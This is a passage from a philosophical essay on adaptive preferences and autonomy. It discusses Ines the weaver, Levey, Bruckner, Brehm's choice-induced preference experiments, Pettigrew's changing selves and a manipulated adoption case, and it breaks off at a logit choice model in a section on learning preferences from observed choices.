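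Begon offers Nussbaum and Sen a different solution by separating two things that critics might mean when they call a preference adaptive. They might mean that it is a bad guide to what is good for the person, or to what others owe her. A wheelchair user may be happy never to visit the town library, which has only stairs. She may be right that her life is no worse for it, but the town still owes her a ramp. We can therefore deny that her contentment settles what the town owes her without questioning her judgement. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* (Begon 2020), she adds that only preferences that are a bad guide to the person's interests are irrational, although she counts both kinds as nonautonomous. Counting the second kind as nonautonomous seems unnecessary. If the woman never goes to the library because she prefers the radio, it is hard to see why that preference isn't her own,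 and the town owes her a ramp whether or not it is.

Barnes's argument leaves room to doubt some reports of contentment. In Vasanti's case there is plenty of independent evidence, including her injuries and her own description of the violence. The argument rules out holding some people's reports to a stricter standard than others'. Having a child also closes off options and changes what people want, but few people tell a happy father that he only likes his life because he can't go back to being childless.

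### Ines's circumstances

Ines passes Khader's test. Weaving is consistent with basic flourishing, so her preference isn't inappropriately adaptive, whether she never thinks about it (variant A), examines it thoroughly (B) or examines it by the standards of her upbringing (C). The test would matter more if the work were ruining her lungs, because Khader would then ask what Ines was likely to do if she examined her preference in better conditions. Her weeks in the classroom in B would be good evidence of that, but in A nobody would know. If she kept weaving after those weeks, knowing about her lungs, her preference would be harmful but not adaptive in Khader's sense.

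Nussbaum could say that the village owed sixteen-year-old Ines a better education, even though she is happy weaving. This is a complaint on Ines's behalf, not a criticism of her preference. If people in the town say that she only thinks she likes weaving because she could never get to the college, Barnes would ask them for evidence other than the college's distance.

On Raz's theory, whether Ines's choice at sixteen was autonomous depends on what else she could have done. If she could have farmed or kept a shop, she may have had enough acceptable options without teaching. If her only alternative to the loom was hunger, she didn't have enough, and reflecting on her choice at the time would not have made it autonomous. When the college opens nearby, her options improve equally in all three variants, including the one in which she never thinks about it. Stoljar's discussion of neutral theories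 suggests one reason to treat C differently from the other two. If Ines's education was so narrow that she can't take seriously any work that doesn't produce a physical object, the college is formally open to her, but she may be no freer to choose it than she was at sixteen.

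## How far ordinary preference development resembles adaptation

Something always limits what a child gets to see and try. A banker's daughter may grow up unable to take weaving seriously as work, and few people would conclude that her preference for banking isn't her own. Ines's case looks different because distance and money kept her from teaching. But if a preference is suspect whenever it responds to limits like these, nearly all preferences may be suspect.

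### Levey's meatloaf

In *Liberalism, Adaptive Preferences, and Gender Equality* (2005), Ann Levey counts a preference as adaptive whenever a person forms it in response to her past choices and the options available to her. Levey loves meatloaf, for example, because she grew up on her mother's excellent meatloaf. She dislikes high heels and make-up because her brothers ridiculed her early attempts to wear them. On this definition, almost every preference is adaptive, including most people's tastes in food, music and company.

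Levey uses the term without trying to discredit anyone. She argues that a gendered division of labour often results from women's choices, and that these choices are fully voluntary when they express the women's own understanding of their good. Liberals therefore have to respect them. She suggests that political action against the division of labour, even if justified, may fail to respect some people's considered choices. This is more candid than declaring the choices involuntary so that overriding them involves no disrespect.

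Bruckner finds the definition too broad. He reserves the term for preferences that people fit to what is feasible, and he denies that Levey's examples qualify. He seems right about the meatloaf. Her mother's cooking gave her the chance to taste it, but she liked it because it was good, and she would presumably have liked it as much in a house that also served roast lamb. The brothers' ridicule is a harder case. The shoes were still in the shops, but a girl who is ridiculed whenever she wears them has lost part of the option of wearing them.

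Even the narrower definition covers a great deal. Suppose nobody in Levey's town had cooked curry, and she would have preferred it to meatloaf if somebody had. Then she ranks meatloaf first partly because curry wasn't available. Bruckner can accept this, since he thinks many adaptive preferences are perfectly good. The narrower definition helps clarify what adaptation is, but it doesn't explain why anyone should worry about it.

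### Reasons that change with the options

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) accepts that much adaptation is harmless and tries to identify the kind that isn't. A man choosing between two cars might rank fuel efficiency above an elegant interior because he has a long commute, and then learn that he can't get the efficient car. He may sensibly buy the elegant one, because an option's unavailability is a good reason to stop pursuing it. But if he now decides that fuel efficiency was never so important, he has made a mistake, because the commute that was his reason for the ranking is as long as before.

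The article's central case is a change in the content of someone's reasons rather than in their weight. As an invented example, a woman might call a job stimulating until the firm turns her down, and exhausting afterwards, although the job hasn't changed. A person whose reasons change in this way treats an option's unavailability as if it were relevant to the option's merits.

The article offers this as an answer to Dorsey, who argued that adaptation never explains what is wrong with a preference. Dorsey could reply that people revise their reasons in response to many irrelevant things. The charm of the salesman with the elegant car might lead the man to decide that fuel efficiency doesn't matter, and he would be making the same mistake even if both cars were still on sale. The account still accurately describes the flaw in the fox's reasoning, but it doesn't settle whether his preference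 was his own.

The account also works best over short periods in which nothing else changes. Over ten years the man with the commute may change jobs, have children and move house, and if he cares less about fuel by the end, his reasons may be good, bad or a mix of both. The account helps even less with Ines at sixteen, because she had never ranked teaching against weaving and so had no earlier reasons to distort.

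### An interest that fades

Most changes of preference are probably slower than the fox's. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, lists several that happen gradually and with no particular cause. People drift from the political left to the right as they age, or from right to left. Someone may come to prefer action to the contemplation she valued in her youth, or a wide circle of acquaintances to a few close friends.

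A simple model with invented numbers shows why such changes are awkward for a theory of autonomy. Suppose that Ines, unlike in the original story, liked the idea of teaching as a girl. Her liking starts at 2 and loses a fifth of its remaining value each year, so after t years it is 2 × 0.8^t. This is about 0.66 after five years and 0.21 after ten. By then her liking is almost gone, but she never decided against teaching in any of those years, so there is no decision that she or anyone else could examine.

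If her liking for weaving stays at 1 throughout, she starts to prefer weaving to teaching just after the end of the third year, when her interest in teaching falls below 1. But nothing special happens to her that week. Her interest in teaching falls by 0.4 in the first year, when her ranking stays the same, and by only 0.2 in the fourth, when it reverses. If she had liked weaving a little more, her ranking would have reversed sooner, even if her interest in teaching had faded in exactly the same way.

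The model also doesn't explain why the interest fades. Perhaps Ines stops thinking about teaching because she knows she can't get to the college. Or perhaps childhood enthusiasms just fade when nobody encourages them. The banker's daughter may have lost a wish to be a sailor in this way. Both causes could contribute. With a college nearby, Ines's interest might still have faded, but by a tenth each year instead of a fifth. She would then have come to prefer weaving after about six and a half years instead of three, and the distance would explain only why she came to prefer it so early.

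Elster's test is whether Ines prefers weaving because she couldn't become a teacher. Between the third year and the middle of the seventh, she prefers weaving only because the college is far away. After that, she would have preferred it wherever the college was. The test therefore implies that her preference becomes her own on a day when nothing happens to her, because of what she would have wanted by then if the college had been nearby. It's hard to believe that anything important about self-government changes on that day.

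### Liking things more after choosing them

Psychologists have studied a much quicker adjustment that follows a choice. Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, recruited 225 women students at the University of Minnesota for what he presented as market research. Each woman rated eight products, including a toaster and a portable radio, from 1 (not at all desirable) to 8 (extremely desirable). As payment, she could choose one of two of these products. She thought the pair had been picked at random, but Brehm had selected two products that she had rated either similarly or about two or three points apart. The experimenter boxed up the product she chose and put it with her things, and then she rated all eight again.

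Women who had chosen between two products they had rated similarly rated them further apart afterwards. After a correction for the ordinary drift of repeated ratings, the gap had grown by 0.92 points among women who had not read a report on the products' good and bad points, and by 0.79 among those who had. Most of the 0.92 came from a fall of 0.66 in the rating of the rejected product, much as Elster would expect of adaptation. Another 30 women received a product as a gift instead of choosing one, and after the same correction their average rating of it had not changed.

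Brehm was testing Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable thinking about the attractions of an option they have rejected, and they relieve the discomfort by thinking less of the option. Brehm left 48 women out of the analysis because they chose the product they had rated lower. He checked the effect of excluding them and thought it couldn't account for his results.

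Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argue that it matters a great deal that Brehm left out women who chose the item they had rated lower. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice reveals something about what a person already liked. A woman who rates the radio slightly above the toaster and then picks the radio probably preferred it all along, perhaps by more than her ratings showed. When she rates the two again, the gap is likely to be wider, even if her preference hasn't changed. A woman who gives the same ratings but picks the toaster probably never liked the radio as much as her first rating suggested.

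Chen and Risen illustrate the problem with an experiment on four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom. Each child chose between two stickers, A and B, which she had rated equally, and then between the rejected B and a third sticker, C, with the same rating. The children took B only 37% of the time. Rejecting B could have made them like it less, but a similar result would be likely even if their preferences never changed. Suppose each child had a slight, fixed order of preference that the ratings were too coarse to detect. A child who picks A over B probably has one of the three orders that put A above B (ABC, ACB or CAB), and two of those put C above B. We should therefore expect children to choose B over C only about a third of the time.

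Chen and Risen also offered a general proof that Brehm's design will produce a false shift whenever ratings and choices follow stable preferences imperfectly. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the general claim is wrong. Chen and Risen assume that a gap between two items' first ratings will, on average, recur in the second ratings. But a gap that is partly due to chance tends to shrink, which can cancel or outweigh the false shift. The claim does hold when the two items start with equal ratings, because there is no gap to shrink. Alós-Ferrer and Shi still regard the design as flawed, since it can produce a shift when no preference has changed.

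Chen and Risen's own experiments show how large the problem can be. They had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. Among the early choosers, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. Among the late choosers they moved apart by 1.75 places, although these students hadn't yet chosen when they ranked the prints again. In another experiment, 100 students knew that they would get the print they picked. The prints then moved apart by 1.94 places among early choosers and 0.94 among late choosers, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

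One way round the difficulty is to make people believe they have chosen when they haven't, because a sham choice can't reveal what they already liked. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) did this with holiday destinations. People thought they were choosing between options shown too briefly to see consciously, but the options were dummies and the experimenters had already fixed the outcome. According to *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people's ratings afterwards rose for the destinations they believed they had picked, but not when they believed a computer had picked.

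Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no evidence that publication bias explained it. In a comparison of two groups with an effect of that size, a random person who had chosen would show a larger shift than a random person who hadn't about 61% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, still see serious shortcomings in the evidence that choosing an option makes it more appealing when the choice carried no information. On balance, choosing something probably makes people like it a little more.

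It is less clear how long this lasts. Sharot and her colleagues later had 39 undergraduates rate 80 holiday destinations and still found the shift after two and a half to three years, as PsyPost reported in *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make even three years later*. But *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes an experiment in Singapore in which people chose between faces and the experimenters sometimes secretly switched the one they had picked. Two weeks later, the switching made no difference to how attractive people found the faces.

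We can learn little about Ines from these experiments. Preferring a toaster is different from preferring a way of life, and a shift of less than a point between two similar products needn't add up to anything over thirty years. The students also rejected an option themselves, whereas Ines never had the chance to turn down teaching. If Sharot's result carries over, people who believe they made the choice themselves should show the effect, and people whose circumstances determined the outcome should not. The effect should therefore be stronger in the banker's daughter, who could have become a lawyer but chose banking, than in Ines.

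Still, this shows that something close to sour grapes happens to people with plenty of options. The student who has just chosen the radio thinks less of the toaster, though it makes toast as well as before. By the standard from the car buyer example, she has probably made a small mistake. If free and well-informed people make such mistakes about ordinary choices, the mistakes can't be what sets oppressed or deprived people apart.

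### Values before and after a change of life

Police officers tend to value conformity more than artists do. They might have learned this from the job, or they might have joined because they already valued it. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, tried to separate these explanations by studying new police recruits during training, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. They measured each group's values soon after the transition began and again later, and compared the early results with those of a reference group.

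In all three studies, people's values already suited the new life early on, as one would expect if they had chosen that life to fit their values. The shift towards the values of the new setting was clearer when more of a person's life changed, and clearest among the migrants. Training mainly changes a recruit's working day, whereas the Polish migrants had new work, neighbours, language and culture all at once. Bardi and colleagues suggest that people can usually keep a value that is of no use in their job. For example, a police officer who prizes independence can pursue it in his hobbies, or look for a post in which he designs training programmes.

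Pettigrew cites this research for his example of someone who values independence, joins the police and slowly becomes a conformist, as he says recruits nearly always do. But the findings suggest that recruits' values mostly fit the police from the beginning. They better support another of his examples, in which someone moves abroad and takes on the values of the new country.

Even so, the early measurements came after the recruits had started, and some recruits may have adopted the outlook of the police while preparing to apply. The larger gap is that the studies begin with adults. If a recruit's parents and school had taught him to value conformity by the time he was twenty, then their influence also shaped his choice of a job that suited his values. Self-selection into an occupation shows that the occupation didn't form the recruit's values, but not that he formed them independently of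 his circumstances.

Other studies disagree about how much later events matter. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) found that people's values changed more when they had been through more life events, and that age made little difference once those events were taken into account. But *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* (Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle, 2014) found that the values of middle-aged people stayed much the same through a wide range of good and bad events. Atherton (2021) reports that major life goals were moderately to highly stable between the ages of 18 and 40, although on average people attached less importance to them as they got older. Atherton's two findings can both be true if stability means that people keep their places relative to one another, as they would if everyone's ambitions shrank by a fifth.

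An adult's central values therefore seem unlikely to fade nearly as fast as in the model. A girl's interest in a job she has never tried may well fade that fast, and Ines's preference formed when she was a girl. The evidence on adults makes the early years more important, since values that barely change after eighteen must have largely formed before then.

### What could mark the bad cases

If gradual adjustment to circumstances is enough to disqualify a preference, few preferences count as autonomous. The preference for meatloaf in Levey's example would be disqualified, and so would the values that the Polish migrants took on in Britain. Explaining what is wrong with the fox's preference does not justify excluding so many others. So a defender of a formation view needs to identify a narrower fault than responsiveness to one's options.

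Colburn's notion of covert influence is narrower. Ines can probably say "I stopped thinking about teaching because there was no way to do it" and go on preferring weaving, so slow fading need not be covert. Brehm's student is a harder case for him. She can hardly go on thinking the toaster worse if she believes her only reason is that she turned it down. But she ranked the radio higher before she chose it, and the covert process only widened the gap, so the ranking itself passes his test. If she had been indifferent and choosing had created the ranking, however, Colburn would have to say that her preference for the radio isn't autonomous, and many harmless preferences probably began that way.

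The deliberative account can also allow for slow changes, as long as the person's powers of judgement played some part in them. Ines's interest in teaching might have faded as she gradually learned what a teacher's life was like, or because nobody ever mentioned it. Her interest could have faded at the same pace in both cases, but on this account her preference would be her own only in the first.

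Reflection views can accept all of this, because they never required a preference to have formed in a good way. But when preferences change slowly, the timing of reflection matters. At seventeen, Ines would compare weaving with a career that still attracted her strongly. At twenty-six, she would compare it with one for which she had almost no feeling left, and she might sincerely endorse weaving without being able to recall what she had once seen in teaching. Deciding is also a choice, and the experiments suggest that choosing can itself strengthen a preference. If in variant B she loves weaving more after turning down the college, some of the increase may have come from the decision, so the increase is weak evidence that she decided well.

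Weimer's version of continuing control has a different weakness, because a slow change may never produce the disturbing or unexpected evidence that is supposed to prompt a review. Each year Ines is nearly as interested in teaching as she was the year before. She could be ready to review her preference and never be prompted to. If she came across an old letter in which she had begged her parents to send her to the college, she might be startled by how much she had changed, and that would call for a review, but it would be a matter of luck that she had kept the letter.

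Views based on the content of preferences or a person's circumstances are least weakened if nearly all preferences turn out to be adaptive. Nussbaum and Raz can object to what Vasanti or Ines was deprived of without claiming that either woman's preferences formed in an unusual way. Levey's position has the same advantage, since she can call nearly all preferences adaptive and still argue about which arrangements are unjust. But these views are less useful for deciding whether a particular preference is the person's own. Showing that a woman had too few options at sixteen, for example, doesn't settle whether her love of the work that was open to her is her own.

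It seems most plausible that gradual adjustment is not wrong in itself, and that the bad cases involve some further fault. Sometimes the person lacks something others owe her, or somebody shaped her wants for his own benefit. Both can be true even if nothing is wrong with how she now holds the preference. The fault most relevant to self-government is that a preference persists only because the person doesn't know, or can't consider, what sustains it. To find out whether a preference is like that, someone has to show her the cause and the alternatives and see what she does.

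## When later endorsement can be trusted

Showing a woman the causes of her preference and the alternatives open to her only helps if she can judge them well, and her upbringing may have shaped her judgement too. In Marilyn Friedman's example of an obedient wife, the wife's upbringing gave her the attitude that condemns her reluctance to wash the dishes. A hierarchical account of autonomy gives that higher-order attitude authority, so on this account she governs herself by suppressing her reluctance. Friedman suggests that she would be more autonomous if she acted on the reluctance and tried to change the attitude that condemns it. Colburn thinks Friedman's view is the more intuitive one.

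The reluctance gives her a reason to question her upbringing, because the upbringing should have removed it and didn't quite succeed. Being a lower-order desire doesn't make the reluctance special, and she may simply be lazy. Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, may have less reason to question her deference. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career, and thinks her own friendships insignificant by comparison. If she feels no reluctance about any of this, nothing in her own mind gives her a reason to doubt her deference, and she will endorse it sincerely.

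### The regress

One might add that endorsement counts only if the standards behind it are autonomous too. Suppose the wife in Friedman's example believes that a good wife obeys without resentment. Whether that belief is autonomous presumably depends on whether she would endorse it by some further standard, such as that a daughter should honour what her mother taught her. But then we need to ask whether that standard is autonomous. The questions either go on for ever, lead back to a standard she has already used, or stop at one she has never endorsed.

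Taken at face value, this regress would rule out autonomy for everybody. Babies have no autonomous standards, so if only autonomous standards could make a preference autonomous, no child could ever acquire her first autonomous preference or become an autonomous adult. Anyone who thinks that some adults are autonomous therefore has to accept that autonomy can develop out of standards that weren't autonomous. We still need to explain how this happens, and why it hasn't happened to the wife.

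Frankfurt held that the series of higher-order desires ends when a person wholeheartedly identifies with a desire. But a sufficiently thorough upbringing also produces wholeheartedness, and the Deferential Wife may be as wholehearted as anyone.

Dworkin and Christman do better by setting conditions on how a person reflects. She needn't also endorse the standards she uses, as long as hypnosis, intimidation or something similar didn't distort her reflection. This ends the regress, because being free of such influences isn't another act of endorsement. However, the wife in Friedman's example wasn't hypnotised. Her parents taught her a rule, as all parents do, and these conditions exclude her endorsement only if someone can explain why teaching her that particular rule subverted her judgement. Quante's presumption of autonomy leaves the same question open.

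Another reply drops the assumption, which Pettigrew and Colburn both question, that some attitudes have authority over the rest. If first-order and second-order desires can correct each other, there is no top level whose authority needs to be certified. A carpenter with six old rulers can compare them and discover that one is warped, even though nobody ever certified any of them. In the same way, the wife's reluctance and her rule can each count against the other.

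Checking a preference against a person's other values seems the most promising way to judge whether her later endorsement can be trusted, but it fails if the same distorting influence shaped all of those values. They may then agree with one another and all be mistaken. The Deferential Wife, who habitually puts her husband's wishes before her own, may be in this position. She would need a test from outside those values, such as a friendship with someone whose marriage is different or a year of living alone, and she would have to be willing to change her mind because of it. Her endorsement deserves more trust if it has survived an experience that could have overturned it.

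### A manipulated adoption

Governments sometimes steer people's choices without forbidding anything, for example by putting organ donation at the top of a list of options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who wrote the standard book on such "nudges", proposed judging them by whether they make people better off "as judged by themselves". In Pettigrew's version of the test, a nudge is compatible with autonomy if the person, once she knows how it worked, is happy with both the influence and her decision.

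Pettigrew develops a counterexample from work by Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul. In it, Joan has a close group of friends, helps to run a club for disabled adults, and is firmly opposed to adopting a child. Her government wants her to adopt, and uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until she agrees. Over the following months she comes to love the child. When she learns of the government's methods, she says she is glad it used them, because raising this child is the most important thing in her life and she wouldn't have done it otherwise. The campaign passes the test, but it hardly seems compatible with her autonomy.

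The test works much better for a flu jab. Someone indifferent to the jab already wants to avoid a week in bed, so she can judge the nudge afterwards by a standard she held beforehand. Joan has no obvious standard of this kind. Pettigrew considers the suggestion that one underlying preference remains constant through such changes. A man might prefer rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety because at both ages he prefers whatever gives him most physical pleasure. But it is hard to find an underlying preference that explains why Joan preferred her friends and the club before the adoption and prefers the child now.

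Becoming a parent is a standard example of what Paul calls a transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such an experience teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way, and also changes her core preferences or goals. Both changes make Joan's later approval difficult to interpret. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the test doesn't give a unique answer for decisions of this kind, since people might be happy with their choices either way. Suppose a government could manipulate people into or out of parenthood, and nine in ten would be glad of the outcome in either case. The government could then defend either campaign, on the same population, by citing people's later approval.

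Joan's reason for approving of the methods is also a poor one, because she hasn't really assessed them. She approves because they led to the child, and she would have the same reason to approve of blackmail, kidnapping or a clerical error if that had led to the child instead.

### Two verdicts on Joan

The government wronged Joan when it manipulated her into signing the papers, and nothing she feels later can turn that into consent. But her love for the child and her preference for raising the child may still be her own now. Similarly, a man whose rival cheats him out of a job, and who then finds work he likes better, can say both that the rival wronged him and that he wouldn't go back.

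If we denied that the preference was hers, the government could take the child away and answer her protests by saying that she only wants to keep him because of its campaign. That would wrong her a second time. Her wish to keep the child gives her a claim against the government, even though the government is partly responsible for that wish. But if we denied that the campaign wronged her, a government would be free to do anything to people that they could eventually learn to like.

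Joan differs here from the weaver whose outlook neurologists implanted. The campaign explains why Joan signed, but it only very remotely explains why she loves the child. She came to love him by living with him, getting up in the night and finding out what made him laugh. If the government had also been drugging her coffee to make her dote on him, the second verdict would be much less secure.

### Which time counts

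Pettigrew raises a general problem for views that rely on endorsement. A person's disposition to endorse her preferences depends partly on those preferences, so it changes when they do, and these views must specify when she has to endorse them. If she must endorse them while she has them, an addict may count as autonomous. If she must endorse them at some other time, many people who go through transformative experiences won't count as autonomous, because they don't endorse their later preferences beforehand. Pettigrew points out that second-order preferences don't help, since they often change along with the first-order ones. For example, Joan used to prefer being someone who put her friends first, and now prefers being someone who puts the child first.

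Pettigrew's own theory of rational choice averages the values that a person's selves at different times give to an outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the adoption Joan values adopting at 2 and staying childless at 6. If she adopts, her later self will value it at 9, and if she doesn't, her later self will still value childlessness at 6. If we ignore earlier selves and give the later self a share w of the weight, adopting scores 2(1 − w) + 9w and staying childless scores 6. Adopting wins if w is more than about 0.57, so Joan needs to know how much weight her later self should get, which Pettigrew leaves open. The calculation is also easy to exploit. If something strengthened her later attachment from 9 to 15, adopting would win whenever w was above about 0.31.

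Pettigrew offers averaging as a theory of how to choose and doesn't claim that it settles questions about autonomy. For those, it seems better to consider a person's attitudes at more than one time. Whether an influence respected Joan depends mostly on what she would have accepted when the government used it, and she would have been outraged. (This can't be the only test for children, who would refuse much of their schooling.) Whether the preference is hers now depends on how she relates to it now, since she is supposed to be governing her present life. But present endorsement can't be enough by itself, because the willing addict has it too. Pettigrew's dilemma is hardest for views that make endorsement the only condition.

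Pettigrew also asks whether autonomy belongs to the separate selves or to the whole person. Different answers may explain some of the disagreement about Joan. Someone who looks at her whole life sees that a government chose its direction, while someone who looks at the last few years sees a mother doing what she most wants to do.

Rosa Terlazzo defends a similar pair of verdicts about well-being, arguing that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad for her from another. Suppose a girl wants to study engineering, but her village closes its school to girls at twelve. At forty, she has run a large household for twenty years, is proud of it, and would no longer gain much from an engineering course. Preferring the household may now be better for her than preferring engineering. But from her point of view at twelve, a different future, with a different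 transformation in it, would have been better.

If Terlazzo is right, the village can't excuse the closure because the woman's preference is good for her now, and a reformer can't infer from the injustice that she ought to want something else. But Terlazzo's argument doesn't show that the preference is autonomous. A preference can be good for someone who has had no say in it, as a taste for vegetables is good for a toddler.

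### How much reflection has to take in

Bruckner left open how much information, short of full information, a person needs when she reflects. The best-known arguments against requiring full information come from the theory of well-being, where several philosophers have held that what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew everything relevant.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Her actual desire is a bad guide to what is good for her. David Enoch had objected that people who base value on desire have no justification for improving the desires first. In his analogy, we charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be right, even with a flat battery.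 Sobel replies that an uninformed desire is for the object as the person falsely imagines it, not for the object as it really is.

Both points apply to autonomy. Anyone who thinks endorsement confers autonomy faces a version of Enoch's objection, since it isn't clear why the endorsement would have to be well informed. Sobel's reply answers it well. If Ines turns down teaching because she pictures a man shouting at rows of frightened children, and the new college trains nobody to teach that way, she hasn't yet turned down the work that is open to her.

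Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains how the full-information theory of well-being developed. Giving someone the facts isn't enough, because she may not understand them, and even if she does, she may not know what a life would be like without living it. So the theory comes to require that she has experienced every life open to her. But the resulting person is so different from the original that her desires for herself are a poor guide to what is good for the original. For example, she may have learned to love expensive wine that the original couldn't tell from vinegar. Peter Railton therefore asked what the fully informed person would want her ordinary self to want.

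Sobel considers informed-desire theories the most plausible available, but he doubts that anyone could have all the experience they require. For example, a person can't experience all of her possible first kisses, because inexperience is part of what a first kiss is like, and after a few kisses she is no longer inexperienced. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general point that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

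One could try to avoid this by making her forget each life before she starts the next. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum summary of Sobel's original argument, distinguishes this forgetful judge from one who lives the lives in sequence and remembers them. The forgetful judge gives a separate verdict from inside each life, and the verdicts may conflict. The summary replies that Sobel demands a judge who never errs, which no way of judging could provide. A comment below it adds that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for her. That seems reasonable and fits Joan, but it means more information won't always settle the matter.

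Connie Rosati raises a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She begins with choices, such as that between a religious life and a secular one, that would affect what a person came to love and hate. She calls the fully informed self the "Ideal Advisor". According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that someone able to appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness would have to be such a chameleon that she had no personality left with which to prefer either. Norlin doubts that Rosati has proved it impossible to appreciate both lives and still prefer one.

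Rosati also argues that a person may not care what her Advisor wants. The Advisor needs empathy to understand how much the person hurts others by pointing out their faults. But if the person herself has no empathy, her Advisor's wishes may move her no more than an imaginary chocolate-lover's cravings would move someone who hates chocolate. This matters even more for autonomy than for well-being. If Ines's preference for weaving counted as her own only when some better-informed woman approved of it, someone else would be governing her.

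In Shemmer's example of what goes wrong, a man's fully informed self converts to a religion, which the information permits but doesn't require, and then wants him to convert too. It would be unreasonable for the man to convert merely because he learned that his informed self wants him to. Shemmer holds that the informed self must be able to justify the advice, at least in principle, to someone the man has good reason to trust. Otherwise it "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition". Joan before the adoption could make the same objection to the later Joan who is grateful for the campaign.

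Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options, and not to a theory that requires only what she is capable of knowing. That would still be a great deal. A more useful limit is to require only the knowledge that bears on why her endorsement is in doubt. Ines's preference for weaving is in doubt because teaching was closed to her when she formed it, so she needs to find out about teaching. She doesn't need to find out about deep-sea welding, or to live thirty years as a teacher first. The wife in Friedman's example needs to find out what becomes of women who don't obey.

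### Four possible requirements

Suppose we require people to know where a preference came from. Joan passes easily because she knows all about the campaign, but she already loved the child when she heard of it, so the knowledge came too late to affect what she thinks of him. Ines in variant B may fail if she never asked herself why she didn't consider teaching at sixteen, but it would be odd to disregard everything she learned in the classroom because of that. Knowing the origin matters when something hidden sustains a preference, as with the subliminal messages before Joan signed. Otherwise, it seems enough that the person would still endorse the preference if they knew its origin.

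Joan has real acquaintance with the alternatives, more than almost anyone who chooses between parenthood and childlessness, because she has lived both ways. Being the mother of a small boy may make her remember the club and the evenings with her friends unfairly, but she isn't guessing what that life was like. She can't return to it, though. She could only give the child up, which is different from never having adopted him, and much worse. So when she endorses being his mother, she is endorsing the choice to remain his mother, which doesn't amount to endorsing how she became one.

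Ines in B has only a few weeks' experience of teaching. Ten years in a school might have changed what she cared about, and she could not have learned that from a visit. Still, those weeks covered what was in doubt, and she could have found that she liked the work.

In variant C, she could spend the same weeks in the same classroom and learn much less, because she judges both jobs by her rule about work you can hold in your hands. When a boy who has struggled for a month reads a page aloud, she may see it and be pleased for him, but not count it as something the teacher has made. Like Rosati's woman who has no empathy, she has the fact in front of her but lacks what she needs to appreciate it. Acquaintance can't make an endorsement trustworthy if the person's standards already determine what she is able to notice.

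This suggests requiring reasons that are independent of the origin, but only in a weak sense. It seems enough that a reason's force doesn't depend on the origin, even if the reason exists because of it. Joan's reasons for loving the child appear to meet this requirement. If some treatment removed the effects of the subliminal messages on her, she would presumably go on loving him for the same reasons as before. A stricter requirement, that her reasons could have existed without the campaign, would rule them all out, since without it she would never have met the child. It would also rule out the reasons of a man who loves his wife but met her only because he got on the wrong train.

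Ines in B has it as well. Thirty-five years among weavers have trained her eye and hands, which explains why she enjoys the loom so much. But the pleasure and the money are real, and she doesn't have to rely on her upbringing to confirm either. In C, her reason for preferring weaving is a rule she learned from the same people who taught her to weave. The rule may still be true, but citing it adds little support to the preference, like checking a newspaper's story in a second paper that copied it. The wife in Friedman's example has the same problem when she cites her belief in obedience to condemn her reluctance. Her reluctance doesn't come from that training, which is a reason to take it seriously.

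The last candidate is the ability to revise. If this means being able to shed the preference, in Mele's sense, Joan probably fails, along with most other parents. It seemed wrong to hold this against the devoted father, and it isn't obvious why we should hold it against her. But she does need to be able to change her judgement. Suppose the boy turned out to have a grandmother who had been searching for him since he was born. Joan might be unable to love him any less, but she should be able to conclude that he ought to know his grandmother, or even live with her. If no fact about him could change what Joan thought she should do, her gladness would be poor evidence of anything.

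In B, Ines meets this requirement fairly clearly. She went to the school undecided and asked the teachers what they disliked, which suggests that their answers could have affected her decision. In C, it is hard to tell from outside, because Ines might say that teaching isn't real work and go home to the loom whether or not she could reconsider her rule. An observer would have to see how she responded to something that counted against the rule. If her neighbour's letters to his daughter made her hesitate, and she then decided that weaving was still the work for her because she would be miserable without it, her endorsement could be trusted about as much as in B. If she put the letters down and repeated the rule, it would be reasonable to keep doubting her endorsement, but not to decide on her behalf that she would rather teach.

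## What observed choices can and cannot show

A system that learns what people want from their behaviour usually has less evidence than an observer who could show Ines her neighbour's letters. It has a record of what she chose and, if its designers were careful, of what else she could have chosen.

### Weaving while the college is closed

The usual model of noisy choice needs an option set as well as scores. If C is the option set, the probability that a person chooses c is

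P(c) = exp(β·U(c)) / Σ exp(β·U(c′)),

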